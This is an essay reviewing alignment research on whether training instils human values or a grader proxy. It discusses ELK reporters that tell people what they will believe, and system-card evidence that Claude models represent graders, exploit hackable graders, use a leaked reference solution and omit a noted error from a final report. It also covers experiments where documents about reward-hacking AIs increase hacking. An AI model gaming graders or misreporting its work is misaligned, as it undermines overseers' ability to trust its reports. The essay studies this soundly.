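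The head start over rival concepts is more fragile. A proxy that consists of human values plus a known grader flaw, such as a taste for flattery, still takes more bits than human values because it includes them. But "whatever the grader will mark as good" needn't include them. If the model already has that as a single concept, it takes 20 bits, 210 fewer than human values, so D, the number of extra bits the proxy needs, is minus 210. The model would then favor the grader concept from the first label. If "human values" were also a single concept, the two would start level. With a hundred inputs instead of ten, human values would take 2,300 bits, which would make the grader concept's lead much larger.

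Wentworth's clarification therefore does little to weaken his argument about the amount of data needed, but it may greatly weaken the comparison with the grader concept. The best remaining support for his argument would be that pretraining supplies something more ready-made than a list of inputs. Human writing contains words such as "kind", "fair" and "human values", and a model has to learn what people mean by them.

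### Two senses of "human values"

The commenter who offered the power-outlet analogy distinguished two meanings of "human values". One is the values an ideal philosopher would arrive at after very long reflection. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes coherent extrapolated volition, a long-standing proposal of this kind by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Under his proposal, an AI would predict what an idealised version of humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The commenter says that even after seeing ten examples of such values, they wouldn't recognise what the examples had in common. These values don't appear in any text, and raters can't knowingly reward them.

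A model might still form some idea of the values people would hold if they thought harder. In a 2024 discussion under another of Wentworth's posts, a participant pointed out that knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. People often try and fail to explain their idealised values, and a model could predict those attempts better if it represented what they were trying to describe. Someone else objected that there may be nothing to represent, because neither people's stated values nor their idealised ones form a coherent whole, even for a single person. The analogy depends on there being a correct answer. If reflection would lead different people to different values, a good predictor would represent several sets of values, and training would still have to select one.

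The other sense of "human values" is the ordinary one. The commenter notes that this sense doesn't require a theory of natural abstraction, because a model trained on human language will have seen people use the words and formed concepts to match. One could even prompt the model with "human values" and look at which neurons respond, although the commenter doubts that this would work. The bigger problem is that the ordinary concept is full of contradictions. The commenter expects that an AI that maximised human values as the average YouTube video uses the phrase would produce displays of virtue and signals of group loyalty but do little to improve the world.

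That seems too pessimistic about what ratings could select. To predict text, a model has to distinguish the values in a sermon from those in a hospital's code of ethics or a perfume advertisement, so it should have many narrower concepts as well as the muddled average. In the chatbot example, ratings might select something like "a good professional adviser", which is far more coherent than that average. The commenter also favours narrower concepts, such as following human norms or trying to do what the programmer wants. But a narrower concept applies to fewer questions. The idea of a good adviser includes telling a user that a business plan is weak, but it doesn't settle how much risk a government may impose on future generations.

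*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of influential work in the field, notes that many efforts at "value alignment" never specify what they mean by human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. If values include norms or ways of deliberating, a researcher could find a ranking of outcomes in a model and still miss the values.

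Wentworth says his approach doesn't need to assume that people have a utility function, a single numerical scale on which they rank outcomes. Whatever they have instead only needs to be simple to describe in terms of the model's other concepts. This is an advantage, but the result is hard to check. *Alignment By Default* concedes that we don't know what type of object we are looking for, so we might fail to recognise human values in a model even if they had such a simple description.

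### If the AI's concepts are alien

The discussion with the maths analogy took place under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), which describes what follows if natural abstraction fails. In the extreme case, human concepts have no translation into the AI's terms that is short enough to use. The AI then can't aim at human values or reliably follow instructions, because it can't accurately represent what the words mean. Even an AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that met its definition and used fewer resources. Wentworth thought Yudkowsky held roughly this view, and gave it a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

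Yudkowsky's reply was less extreme. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects its concepts to diverge more from ours when they concern possible actions, and most when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. He gave the example of "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort, so it may sort problems by which of several methods work on them and have no general notion of ease. He considers human values heavily reflective too. Another participant explained that this is because much of what people value concerns their own experiences, such as happiness and pain, and because people want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the world hardly refers to the robot.

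Several people doubted that this makes values hard to learn. One argued that a person could study an intelligent alien species and learn to predict what it values or finds easy to understand, without using the mechanisms of self-reflection. Another noted that an AI with completely alien concepts would learn nothing from human science books and would have to rediscover physics by experiment.

For language models, these replies seem mostly right. A model can't predict the text of a diary without some representation of effort and pain as they affect the writer, so an extreme failure of translation looks unlikely. Yudkowsky's point is stronger when the model must apply such a concept in its own decisions. A model may learn everything people have written about fatigue without having any itself, and it then needs a rule for whose effort should count when it plans. Two rules could fit human writing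 equally well and lead to different actions. The evidence from language models may also not apply to later systems. Wentworth expected the most important AI systems to come after another change as large as the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

### Knowing values and being guided by them

Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed mostly about whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if the AI has a suitable concept for them to point to. Yudkowsky doubts that it can, and Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect it to either. His hopes in 2024 rested on ideas such as "retargeting the search", in which researchers would find the part of a system that looks for ways to reach a goal and change the goal directly. Finding a simple representation of human values would help with that, but the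 method wouldn't rely on ratings to point the AI at those values, as his 2020 scenario did.

A model can represent values in detail without acting on them. The participant who gave the maths analogy expects any efficient predictor of people to have fairly explicit variables for what people value, because predicting people takes little computation when they are treated as pursuing goals. But the participant sees little reason for those variables to be related to the AI's own goals in a way we would like. Another participant compared the model to an actor who plays a serial killer convincingly without feeling any urge to kill. Similarly, a chatbot could accurately represent a user's wish for honest criticism and still flatter them.

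Experiments on value representations therefore need to separate several claims. Researchers could train a probe on a model's internal activity to predict which of two actions people judge to be worse. High accuracy would show that the information is present, and a short description length would show that it is easy to extract. But the probe might only be detecting words such as "murder", so the test should include cases where the wording suggests one judgement and the facts support the other, as well as questions on which cultures disagree. A probe that works only where everyone agrees may have found the inputs to values, or the universal part of values, which Wentworth was already confident about.

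Researchers could test whether a model's representation of human values is natural in Wentworth's sense by comparing it with those of other models. If a simple formula could translate one model's representation into another's, that would suggest both models had learned much the same concept. But the representations could match only because the models were trained on largely the same text, so a match between models trained on text from different languages or periods would be stronger evidence.

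Neither result would show that the representation affects behaviour. A concept can be easy to extract from a model and still not affect a particular decision, so a direct test has to change the representation and check how the model behaves. For example, researchers could weaken a chatbot's representation of the user's interests and see whether it becomes more likely to praise a poor business plan.

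Even if weakening a chatbot's representation of the user's interests clearly made its advice worse, this would not show whether the chatbot acts on human values or only seeks raters' approval. Raters usually prefer answers that serve the user, so a chatbot that seeks only their approval also has to use that representation to predict their ratings. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to combine the intervention with a change in who is grading. A chatbot that acts on human values should rely on the representation to the same degree whoever is grading, whereas one that seeks approval should rely on it less when it believes that the raters reward something else.

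## Whether the proxy is a simple concept for a pretrained model

If pretraining makes the proxy as easy to represent as human values, human values no longer have a head start. One commenter expects this because so much text describes how people train AI systems. The argument is strong for the concept of a grader, fairly strong for known grader flaws, and weak for the exact proxy.

### What text teaches a model about graders

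Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The call centre paid its staff for each call they finished, so they began to". To produce a good completion, such as "hang up on customers with difficult problems", the model needs some representation of what the payment rewards, how that differs from what the manager wanted, and what people do to earn more. Exam guides and job interview advice also discuss what an assessor wants to see. A pretrained model would therefore have the concept "whatever the grader will mark as good" even if nobody had written about machine learning, so a developer couldn't remove it by deleting papers on AI training from the data.

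Writing about AI matters more when the grader's flaw is already known. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. OpenAI had explained how GPT-4o came to flatter its users a year before that cutoff, so the training data could easily have included text about raters who like flattery.

Pretraining text can't describe the exact proxy of a later training run, but it might reveal parts of it indirectly. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data that other models generated, and a model's outputs partly reflect what its graders rewarded. If a company reuses a grader, then even before post-training begins, the new model may learn a format or stock phrase that the grader rewards. But the model would learn it as a way of writing, without any information about scores.

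A model needs more than the concept of a grader and knowledge of the published flaws to score well. In the chatbot example, flattery and correction conflict in one of every 100 comparisons, and raters choose flattery in 60% of those conflicts. A model that always backs the correction agrees with the raters in 40% of the conflicts, and one that always backs flattery agrees in 60%. Knowing about the flaw raises agreement over all comparisons by 0.2 percentage points, and can lower it if the raters lean against flattery.

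To use such facts deliberately, a model also has to recognise that someone will score its answer, guess what kind of grader that is, and recall what such graders reward. Pretraining can teach it general facts about graders, but it has to learn that a grader is present from the prompt or from experience in training.

Training could strengthen the grader concept even if the model doesn't represent itself as an AI in training, though. For example, a request to "solve this problem accurately" might activate a representation of what an examiner would want, because the wording resembles schoolwork. If that representation leads to answers that score better, gradient descent will increase its influence on the model's behaviour.

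Researchers could test the commenter's argument by measuring how well pretrained models predict graders' votes. Language models can learn to do this when trained as reward models, but that training uses a large number of votes, and the question is how few would be enough. Researchers could collect raters' votes on pairs of answers, along with an expert's verdict on which answer in each pair is more useful, and use Voita and Titov's method to count the bits needed to encode each set of labels. If the votes took fewer bits than the verdicts, the proxy would be the simpler concept for that model and those raters.

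The result would probably depend on who the grader is. If it is another language model, a chatbot trained on much the same text might predict the grader's scores by judging its own answer as if someone else had written it. Even some quirks of the exact proxy could then be simple for the chatbot to represent. If the graders were accountants or anonymous users, the chatbot would have less information for predicting their scores.

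### A reporter that copies its labellers

A system could also learn to tell people what they will believe without having a concept of a score. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a planned series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the forecast video would still look fine.

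The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two disagree only when a plan is too sophisticated for people to understand, which is when an honest answer matters most.

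If the people who label the cases make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, since the problem remains even with perfect labels, but chatbot ratings are far from perfect. A chatbot that tells raters what they will believe corresponds to the human simulator, and training favours it whenever a flattering answer wins a vote.

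Whether the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator depends on how close the predictor's concepts are to ours. The translator only needs to specify how each human concept corresponds to something in the predictor, while the simulator needs an entire model of how people reason. When the concepts are close, the translator may therefore be simpler, and a penalty on complexity might be enough to select it. But translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, whereas the size of the simulator depends only on how people think. For example, counting the people in a room takes little work if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, but it takes more and more work if the representation uses molecules, atoms or fields, and at some point simulating a person is simpler.

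Christiano and colleagues admit this example isn't very realistic. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure was enough to reject a proposal. They were more hopeful about penalising computation, because a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas a human simulator has to work out each answer from the video. But the penalty helps only if the training cases are hard enough for this difference to matter, and they don't settle whether anyone could build such a dataset.

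Better labels don't clearly remove the rival either. The developers could have a trusted person tamper with the vault and then use that person's answers as labels, since that person would know exactly what was done. These labels would penalise a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands. Similarly, if a company replaces its crowdworkers with experts, "what the grader will believe" becomes a better guide to the truth but is still a different concept.

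Pretraining changes the comparison of complexity for language models because it supplies much of what both human simulation and translation require. The human simulator's main disadvantage was that it needed a model of human reasoning, and a system that predicts human writing already has much of one. But that system has also learned human concepts such as "diamond" and "stolen", which makes translation simpler too. D, the number of extra bits the proxy needs, could therefore be close to zero, with no reason to expect it to make honesty more likely. Christiano and colleagues suspected something similar of large language models. As these become more capable, they wrote, it would be less and less clear whether the models' words explain their own beliefs or only predict what a person would say.

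Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. Simple linear probes, especially those on the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This is evidence against the fear that translation is hopelessly complex, at least for questions that people can answer themselves. But it doesn't make honesty the default, because these models gave wrong answers even when the right ones were easy to extract.

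"Human simulator" is also too narrow a name for the rival. *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could match the labels by reasoning from the video in its own way, without imitating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another rival, which is a problem for a proposal to reward reporters for giving more varied answers. The reporter could use the predictor's internal activity as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video. Human values have to be simpler than all such rules, including ones nobody has named or written about.

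### Honesty and "say what the user believes"

Simon Skade's *What Values May an AI Learn?* makes the comparison for a chatbot with three components. An actor proposes replies, a world model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic learns to predict the reward from what the world model represents. The chatbot sends the replies that the critic scores highly, so the critic in effect determines the chatbot's goals.

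For the critic to value honesty, it has to compare the proposed reply with what the world model represents as true. Skade thinks the world model probably makes this comparison already, because users react badly to statements they can tell are false. The critic would then only have to use the result. But the world model also represents what the user believes, and it probably compares the reply with that too. The critic could use this second comparison just as easily, and it predicts the reward better, because users give good ratings to falsehoods they don't notice and bad ratings to truths they reject. Training would favor this comparison over honesty, or the critic might never learn to value honesty.

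Skade concludes from the example that niceness isn't optimal, because people make predictable mistakes when giving feedback, and a strategy that anticipates those mistakes gets more reward than one that is simply nice. Skade also concludes that niceness isn't uniquely simple. Skade takes "what the human wants" to mean what the person would like if they knew all the consequences, which seems more complex than whether they will like the text in front of them.

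He attributes the contrary intuition to a habit of expecting other search processes to find the solutions that people would find first. His example comes from an essay by Yudkowsky about a biologist who repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers. The insects evolved to eat eggs and larvae, whereas some biologists had expected animals under such pressure to have fewer young.

In the earlier formula, Skade argues that D is close to zero and that neither e nor d can be. Suppose "say what the user believes" takes one more bit than honesty. If the two conflict in 1% of comparisons, and 40% of the labels in those conflicts go against the proxy, the proxy would overtake honesty after about 850 comparisons. Wentworth's window would then be very short.

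The example probably makes the rival look simpler than it is. A user who asks when the last train leaves often has no belief for the answer to match. The critic then needs another rule, perhaps "say what the user will still accept after checking the timetable", which requires predicting what the user will do next. Whether the answer is true is usually a good substitute for that prediction and is easier to compute. A critic could therefore learn to score answers for honesty when the user has no opinion and for agreement otherwise, much as the CoinRun agent ended up with different goals in its actor and critic.

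Skade also says that current language models don't work like his chatbot. They have no separate critic that starts from nothing, and their reasoning begins as a generalisation from human reasoning in text, which he thinks probably contributes a lot to their being mostly nice. He expects this influence to weaken as companies do more reinforcement learning. Even if he is right, his argument is about systems companies may build later, so it only indirectly supports the claim that today's pretrained models will favour the proxy.

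He suggests two remedies. The first is to keep the AI from learning about rewards, how people train AIs, and the overseers who give the reward. This would help little unless such knowledge makes the proxy easier to adopt, as the commenter on Wentworth's post claims. Later experiments that add documents about training to a model's data provide evidence on that claim. The second remedy is to teach good values early and stop training the critic before it comes to value reward itself, which relies on the same window as Wentworth's proposal.

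### Natural concepts and the prediction of reward

A comment under Skade's post raises a problem for both sides. If natural abstractions exist, they reflect structure in the world, and a world model converges on them because it is trained to represent the world. The critic is trained to predict reward, so natural abstraction constrains it only in a limited way. The critic takes its input from the world model, so it will tend to build its goals out of the world model's concepts. It may also learn whatever natural structure the reward itself has, but the reward is a single number and has much less structure to learn than a camera image.

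This weakens Wentworth's case, because the critic could combine natural concepts such as people, pain and promises into an unnatural goal. It also weakens the commenter's case, because the part of the system that sets its goals won't necessarily adopt "what graders reward" just because it is a natural concept in a model of the world.

Someone replied that single-number rewards from a capable judge can carry a lot of information over a whole training run. A vote between two answers carries at most one bit, so a million votes could in principle specify a 10,000-bit rule many times over. They also noted that developers increasingly let language models score answers against written criteria, which can include ethical ones. A richer reward leaves less to inductive bias, but it also contains more detail about the judge, and a system can learn the criteria as "what is good" or as "what this judge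 checks for".

Neither the comment nor the reply applies directly to a language model that has no separate critic and uses the same network to represent the world and generate text. Researchers have to look inside that network to find out whether a grader concept influences the model.

### Signs of a grader inside Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model released with different safeguards, reports a search of this kind in coding tasks from the model's training. Anthropic uses the term "grader awareness" for signs that the model represents how someone will grade its work. It had also covered grader awareness in its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It ran the new analysis on a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways.

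Anthropic's researchers mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a short English description. They applied it at 50 random points in each transcript and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed grader awareness. They called the awareness nominal if the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, and exploitative if the model being studied seemed to be considering how the grader would see its actions. Almost none of this awareness appeared in the model's visible text.

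Before the search, Anthropic had sorted its coding environments by the risk that a model would exploit their language-model graders. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk group, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. This fits the earlier calculation, in which only cases of disagreement count as evidence for the proxy. A model gains little by thinking about a grader it can't fool.

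These descriptions are not reliable on their own, because the autoencoder can produce false details. The researchers therefore built probes from pairs of short sentences. One sentence stated that the assistant was writing code, and the other added, for example, that a language model would grade its style. The difference in internal activity between the two gave a direction to look for in the transcripts. The high-risk environments matched these directions more closely, possibly only because their prompts look more like training tasks. But within that group, the transcripts that the autoencoder had marked as grader-aware also matched more closely than the others, which is harder to explain by how the prompts look.

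The researchers couldn't measure grader awareness with a third method, sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many simple features. They suggest that the relevant features were missing or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate. They think either problem probably arises because grader awareness is a complex concept composed of others, and that training the autoencoders on more suitable data might help.

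The failed search is some evidence against the proxy being a ready-made feature, as "tree" may be. At the invented figure of 20 bits per concept, suppose that grader awareness, the proxy here, combines three concepts, such as "grader", "this task" and "style", and so takes 60 bits. If "human values" is a single concept of 20 bits, D is 40, and the proxy needs about 34,000 comparisons to overtake it at the noise and conflict rates used above. If human values are a weighted list of ten inputs and take 230 bits, the proxy is still 170 bits simpler. The failed search therefore supports Wentworth's argument only if human values are simpler than a combination of three concepts. Testing that would require running the same search for human values in the same model.

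A concept can also be composite and still be easy to use. The researchers used the sentence pairs to find directions that they could add to the model's activity or subtract from it. When they subtracted these directions, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when they subtracted the direction most specific to exploiting a judge. So the model earned that reward partly because of its representation of a grader.

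The steering mostly changed how the model presented its work. The researchers didn't measure other effects, but they found that the model's solutions and its approach to the coding stayed largely the same, and they saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour. If a concern for the grader had been guiding all of the model's work, suppressing it should have changed more than how the model described that work. However, the researchers deliberately kept the steering weak to avoid lowering the quality of the output, and weak steering may affect only the behaviour that is easiest to change. Anthropic also didn't test whether strengthening the representation would lead to more exploitation.

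Grader awareness was low in transcripts from real use inside the company, which suggests that something about the training environments brings it out. When the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the presentation habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly. Some of those habits must therefore depend on features of the prompt rather than on grader awareness, as a learned habit would. The model seems to have learned two ways of pleasing graders, one that uses its concept of a grader and one that doesn't need it.

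In the high-risk environments, awareness also increased during training, and the nominal kind increased more than the exploitative kind. A monitor that searched only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent guidelines also recorded a rise, though it flagged far fewer cases. Pretraining may have supplied the concept, but the model's use of it grew with reward, as we would expect if the concept is available from the start and training has to select it. We can't tell from the rise alone whether a concern for what users want was there first, because Anthropic didn't track that concern in the same way.

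Individual transcripts show how the concept can enter a decision. In one from Mythos 5, the version history of a coding project contained the finished reference solution, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model used the solution and justified this as ordinary engineering. As it did so, the autoencoder's description mentioned reasoning that had to look like good practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". In another case, Opus 5 was checking expenses and found that two rules counted the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. The autoencoder's description included "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt had never mentioned a grader. The final report contained the doubled total and no note.

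Anthropic found the Opus 5 case in transcripts from an early version of the model that its monitors had already flagged. Tasks represented as graded evaluations came first in the list of patterns there, but the list doesn't show how common they are in ordinary work. In a separate audit of 350 transcripts from tests of hacking and AI research skills, Anthropic found 16 in which Opus 5 discovered a way to score more points but chose not to use it, for example because this would be "gaming" the test. The audit was looking for deliberate underperformance, so it wouldn't have counted cases where the model took the points. Still, the model needed a concept of the grader to recognise these opportunities, and in these 16 cases it used that concept to avoid exploiting them.

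## Whether reading about training errors changes what a model learns

If the commenter on Wentworth's post is right, a model given more text about flawed training should adopt the flawed measure more easily. Researchers can test this by taking copies of one model, giving each copy different text, and then training all the copies in the same way. Comparing existing models can't settle the question, because they also differ in size and post-training.

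### Training a model on invented documents

Synthetic document finetuning is further training on invented articles and papers that lead a model to believe a chosen claim. Researchers first describe a fictional world in which the claim is true and list a few key facts about it. A language model then proposes document types that could mention each fact, such as blog posts or academic papers, and writes documents of each type. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, used 11 facts, 75 document types for each fact and one to ten documents for each document idea. The researchers then train the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining. They often call this step midtraining when it comes between pretraining and post-training.

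Afterwards, the model tends to act as if the claim were true. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises earlier work as finding that such beliefs carry over to related topics and persist when someone argues against them.

The documents can change a model in two ways. In the chatbot example, an article explaining that raters prefer flattery gives the model a concept of a grader flaw. An article reporting that chatbots flatter their users leads the model to expect this behavior from an AI, so a model that predicts what an AI assistant would write may flatter too. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update could have both effects.

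The commenter's argument is about the first effect, which makes the concept more available and so reduces D, the number of extra bits the proxy needs. An expectation could also favor the proxy initially. A developer might reverse that by adding text about well-behaved AIs, but such text wouldn't remove what the model has learned about how raters vote.

### Documents about a model that hacks its rewards

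*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright et al., January 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic with two sets of documents. One set describes Anthropic's model Claude as maximising its reward above all else and hacking whenever it can, and the other describes Claude as putting the user's intent first and never hacking. Both sets discuss reward hacking but give no examples, so a model trained on them couldn't copy a hack. It had to apply a general claim about Claude to tasks that never mentioned the claim.

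The tasks encouraged hacking. For example, one asked for a highly persuasive phone review, and an answer counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. The largest model hacked in 4.7% of cases before it read any of the documents, in 9.1% after the first set and in 3.5% after the second. Haiku, a separate model, went from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set or 2.9% after the second. Two other models didn't fit the pattern, as one showed no increase after the first set, and the smallest, which often failed to stay on task, showed no decrease after the second. Some criteria were vague enough for an honest answer to count as a hack, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates.

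The models wrote private notes before answering, and Hu and colleagues checked these for reasoning about how to maximise reward. In the largest model, the first set of documents raised the rate of such reasoning from 0.5% to 7.3%. The documents changed the model's stated reasoning more than its behaviour, since the odds of such reasoning rose about 16-fold while the odds of hacking only doubled.

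The second set also increased reasoning about reward, to 2.2%, although it reduced hacking, so anyone who measured only hacking would have seen an improvement. Hu and colleagues think reasoning about reward increased because some of those documents presented following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward. The result resembles an early stage of the grader concept, in which a model pursues reward and believes that serving the user will earn it.

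Both sets of documents used words related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so they should have made the concepts about equally available. The gap between 9.1% and 3.5% must therefore come mostly from what the documents claimed. But they made claims about Anthropic's training environments as well as Claude's character. The first set described the environments as easy to exploit and hacking as the most efficient way to get reward, while the second described the environments as secure. A model that already pursued reward would hack more after training on the first set, even if its goal didn't change. Researchers have since measured reward-seeking by using documents to change a model's beliefs about its grader.

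Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training, using either example conversations or rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless, which removed the worst effects. After light training that rewarded only answer format, the model that had read the first set tried to overwrite the test that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model that had read neither set. After realistic post-training, the rate was zero or close to it. Smaller effects on hacking and on flattery of users' political views sometimes remained, but in no clear pattern.

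A follow-up experiment bears more directly on which concept a model adopts. Hu and colleagues took models that had read different documents and trained them on examples of helpful answers. After this training, all the models rarely reasoned about reward. Hu and colleagues then trained them with rewards on tasks like the phone review, using a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those that had read about a reward-maximising Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

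A developer who tested these models after the helpfulness training would have seen almost no trace of the documents, yet the documents still affected how the models reasoned once hacking was rewarded. A learned habit of hacking and a deliberate pursuit of reward could earn the same score on these tasks, so the rewards barely favoured either. The documents seem to have left the models predisposed to pursue reward, even after the helpfulness training. This supports the commenter more strongly than the change from 4.7% to 9.1% does, because it concerns what a model learns from a flawed grader.

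A less interesting explanation is that the helpfulness training only suppressed a way of reasoning that the documents had taught, and the hackable tasks brought it back. The reasoning may also have had little to do with the hacking, which increased in every model. Hu and colleagues built this toy environment from their own test tasks, and the training before it covered only helpfulness, so a company's full post-training might have removed more of what the documents taught. Even so, the result shows that a model can pass a test for reward-seeking after post-training and still be quicker to start seeking reward when a later grader is easy to fool.

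The documents were also far more concentrated than ordinary writing about AI. One set had 92 million tokens (words or parts of words) and the other had 150 million, and the models trained on them three times at the end of pretraining.

### Removing and adding text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ordinary writing about AI by removing it from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text after they filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively, about 9% of the text. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced serious dilemmas. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents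 and well in the other's.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. They had generated 2,671 of the dilemmas from articles and similar sources and used them to produce the invented documents. They took the other 1,503 from textbook material and wrote no documents for them, to see whether the effects would carry over.

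The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The figures after post-training are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The rows on late documents are for extra models given the added text only in the last 9% or 1% of training before post-training.

| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
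|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% | 40% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 28% | 22% | 23% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% | 40% | 15% |
| Bad AIs added in last 9% | 67% | 42% | 60% | 38% |
| Bad AIs added in last 1% | 74% | 43% | 68% | 38% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% | 6% | 7% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% in the first column are both close to guessing. The increase from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model worse, especially since the rate didn't rise on the textbook questions. The late documents are better evidence, because they raised the rate well above 50% on both sets of questions. The good examples also had a clear effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

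These results mainly reflect what a model expects AIs to do. The documents about good AIs often describe the misaligned option before the AI rejects it, so a model that reads them also learns about misconduct. It also reads the documents that were removed for the filtered model. If knowing about bad behaviour were the main problem, this model should have chosen the misaligned action more often than the filtered one, but it did so in 9% of cases, compared with 31% for the filtered model.

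Skade's suggestion of keeping an AI from learning about rewards and training therefore gets only modest support. Filtering reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI has some harmful effect, but the difference shrank to 6 points after post-training. Filtering also made little difference once a model had read about good AIs. After post-training, the filtered model made misaligned choices 7% of the time and the unfiltered one 9%.

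The experiment doesn't test the commenter's claim directly. Its questions, on topics such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. No grader rewarded the models for choosing badly, so the results can't show whether reading about grader flaws makes a model learn to exploit them from fewer examples.

### Why bad examples sometimes led to better behaviour

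The oddest result in the table is that, after identical post-training, the model with bad examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often than the one that read ordinary text. Its rate was 21% compared with 34% on the article questions, and 15% compared with 31% on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

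That would be a helpful effect of availability. A model with a clear concept of AI misconduct could learn from a few examples to avoid the whole category, whereas a model without the concept would have to learn each case separately. However, the models given documents about bad AIs late in training also had the concept, and they were worse after post-training than the model given ordinary text. They were given only about a tenth as many of these documents, and much closer to post-training, so either the amount or the timing could explain the difference. It could also be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

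Tice and colleagues post-trained their models on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, but didn't use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which companies now use to train models to reason. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that included it. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, and another copy on the same number about bad AIs. They trained a third copy on neither set. All three copies were then trained to reason on mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training.

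On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy that had read about good AIs still did best and the one that had read about bad AIs did worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. This pattern didn't hold in more realistic tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations that tended to provoke deception and coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating. On most of the chat tests, the copies that had read about good and bad AIs did about the same. The copy that had read about good AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, but the copy that had read about bad AIs did better in a test of concern for people's well-being. When the three copies acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

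Both copies that had read documents did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that making alignment more prominent in the model's knowledge may have mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents behaved well. If so, availability would again have helped, though the models may also have become better at recognising that they were being tested.

The OpenAI experiment is evidence that a general expectation about AIs has little lasting effect on a capable model's behaviour in realistic situations. It is much weaker evidence about the grader concept, because its documents were about dilemmas such as whether to report a security flaw, not about what graders reward. It also used only one kind of document, totalling about 340 million tokens.

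### When the same examples teach different rules

The documents should matter most when later training leaves a question open. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow the Charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns, or keep costs down to maximise profit. The Charter resembles human values because it includes many considerations, while profit resembles a proxy because it is a single number that is easy to measure.

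The researchers trained copies of an open model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents. One copy's documents described AIs that follow the Charter, and another's described AIs that maximise profit. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two rules always gave the same answer. The documents changed which rule each copy learned. In test cases where the rules disagreed, the first copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time.

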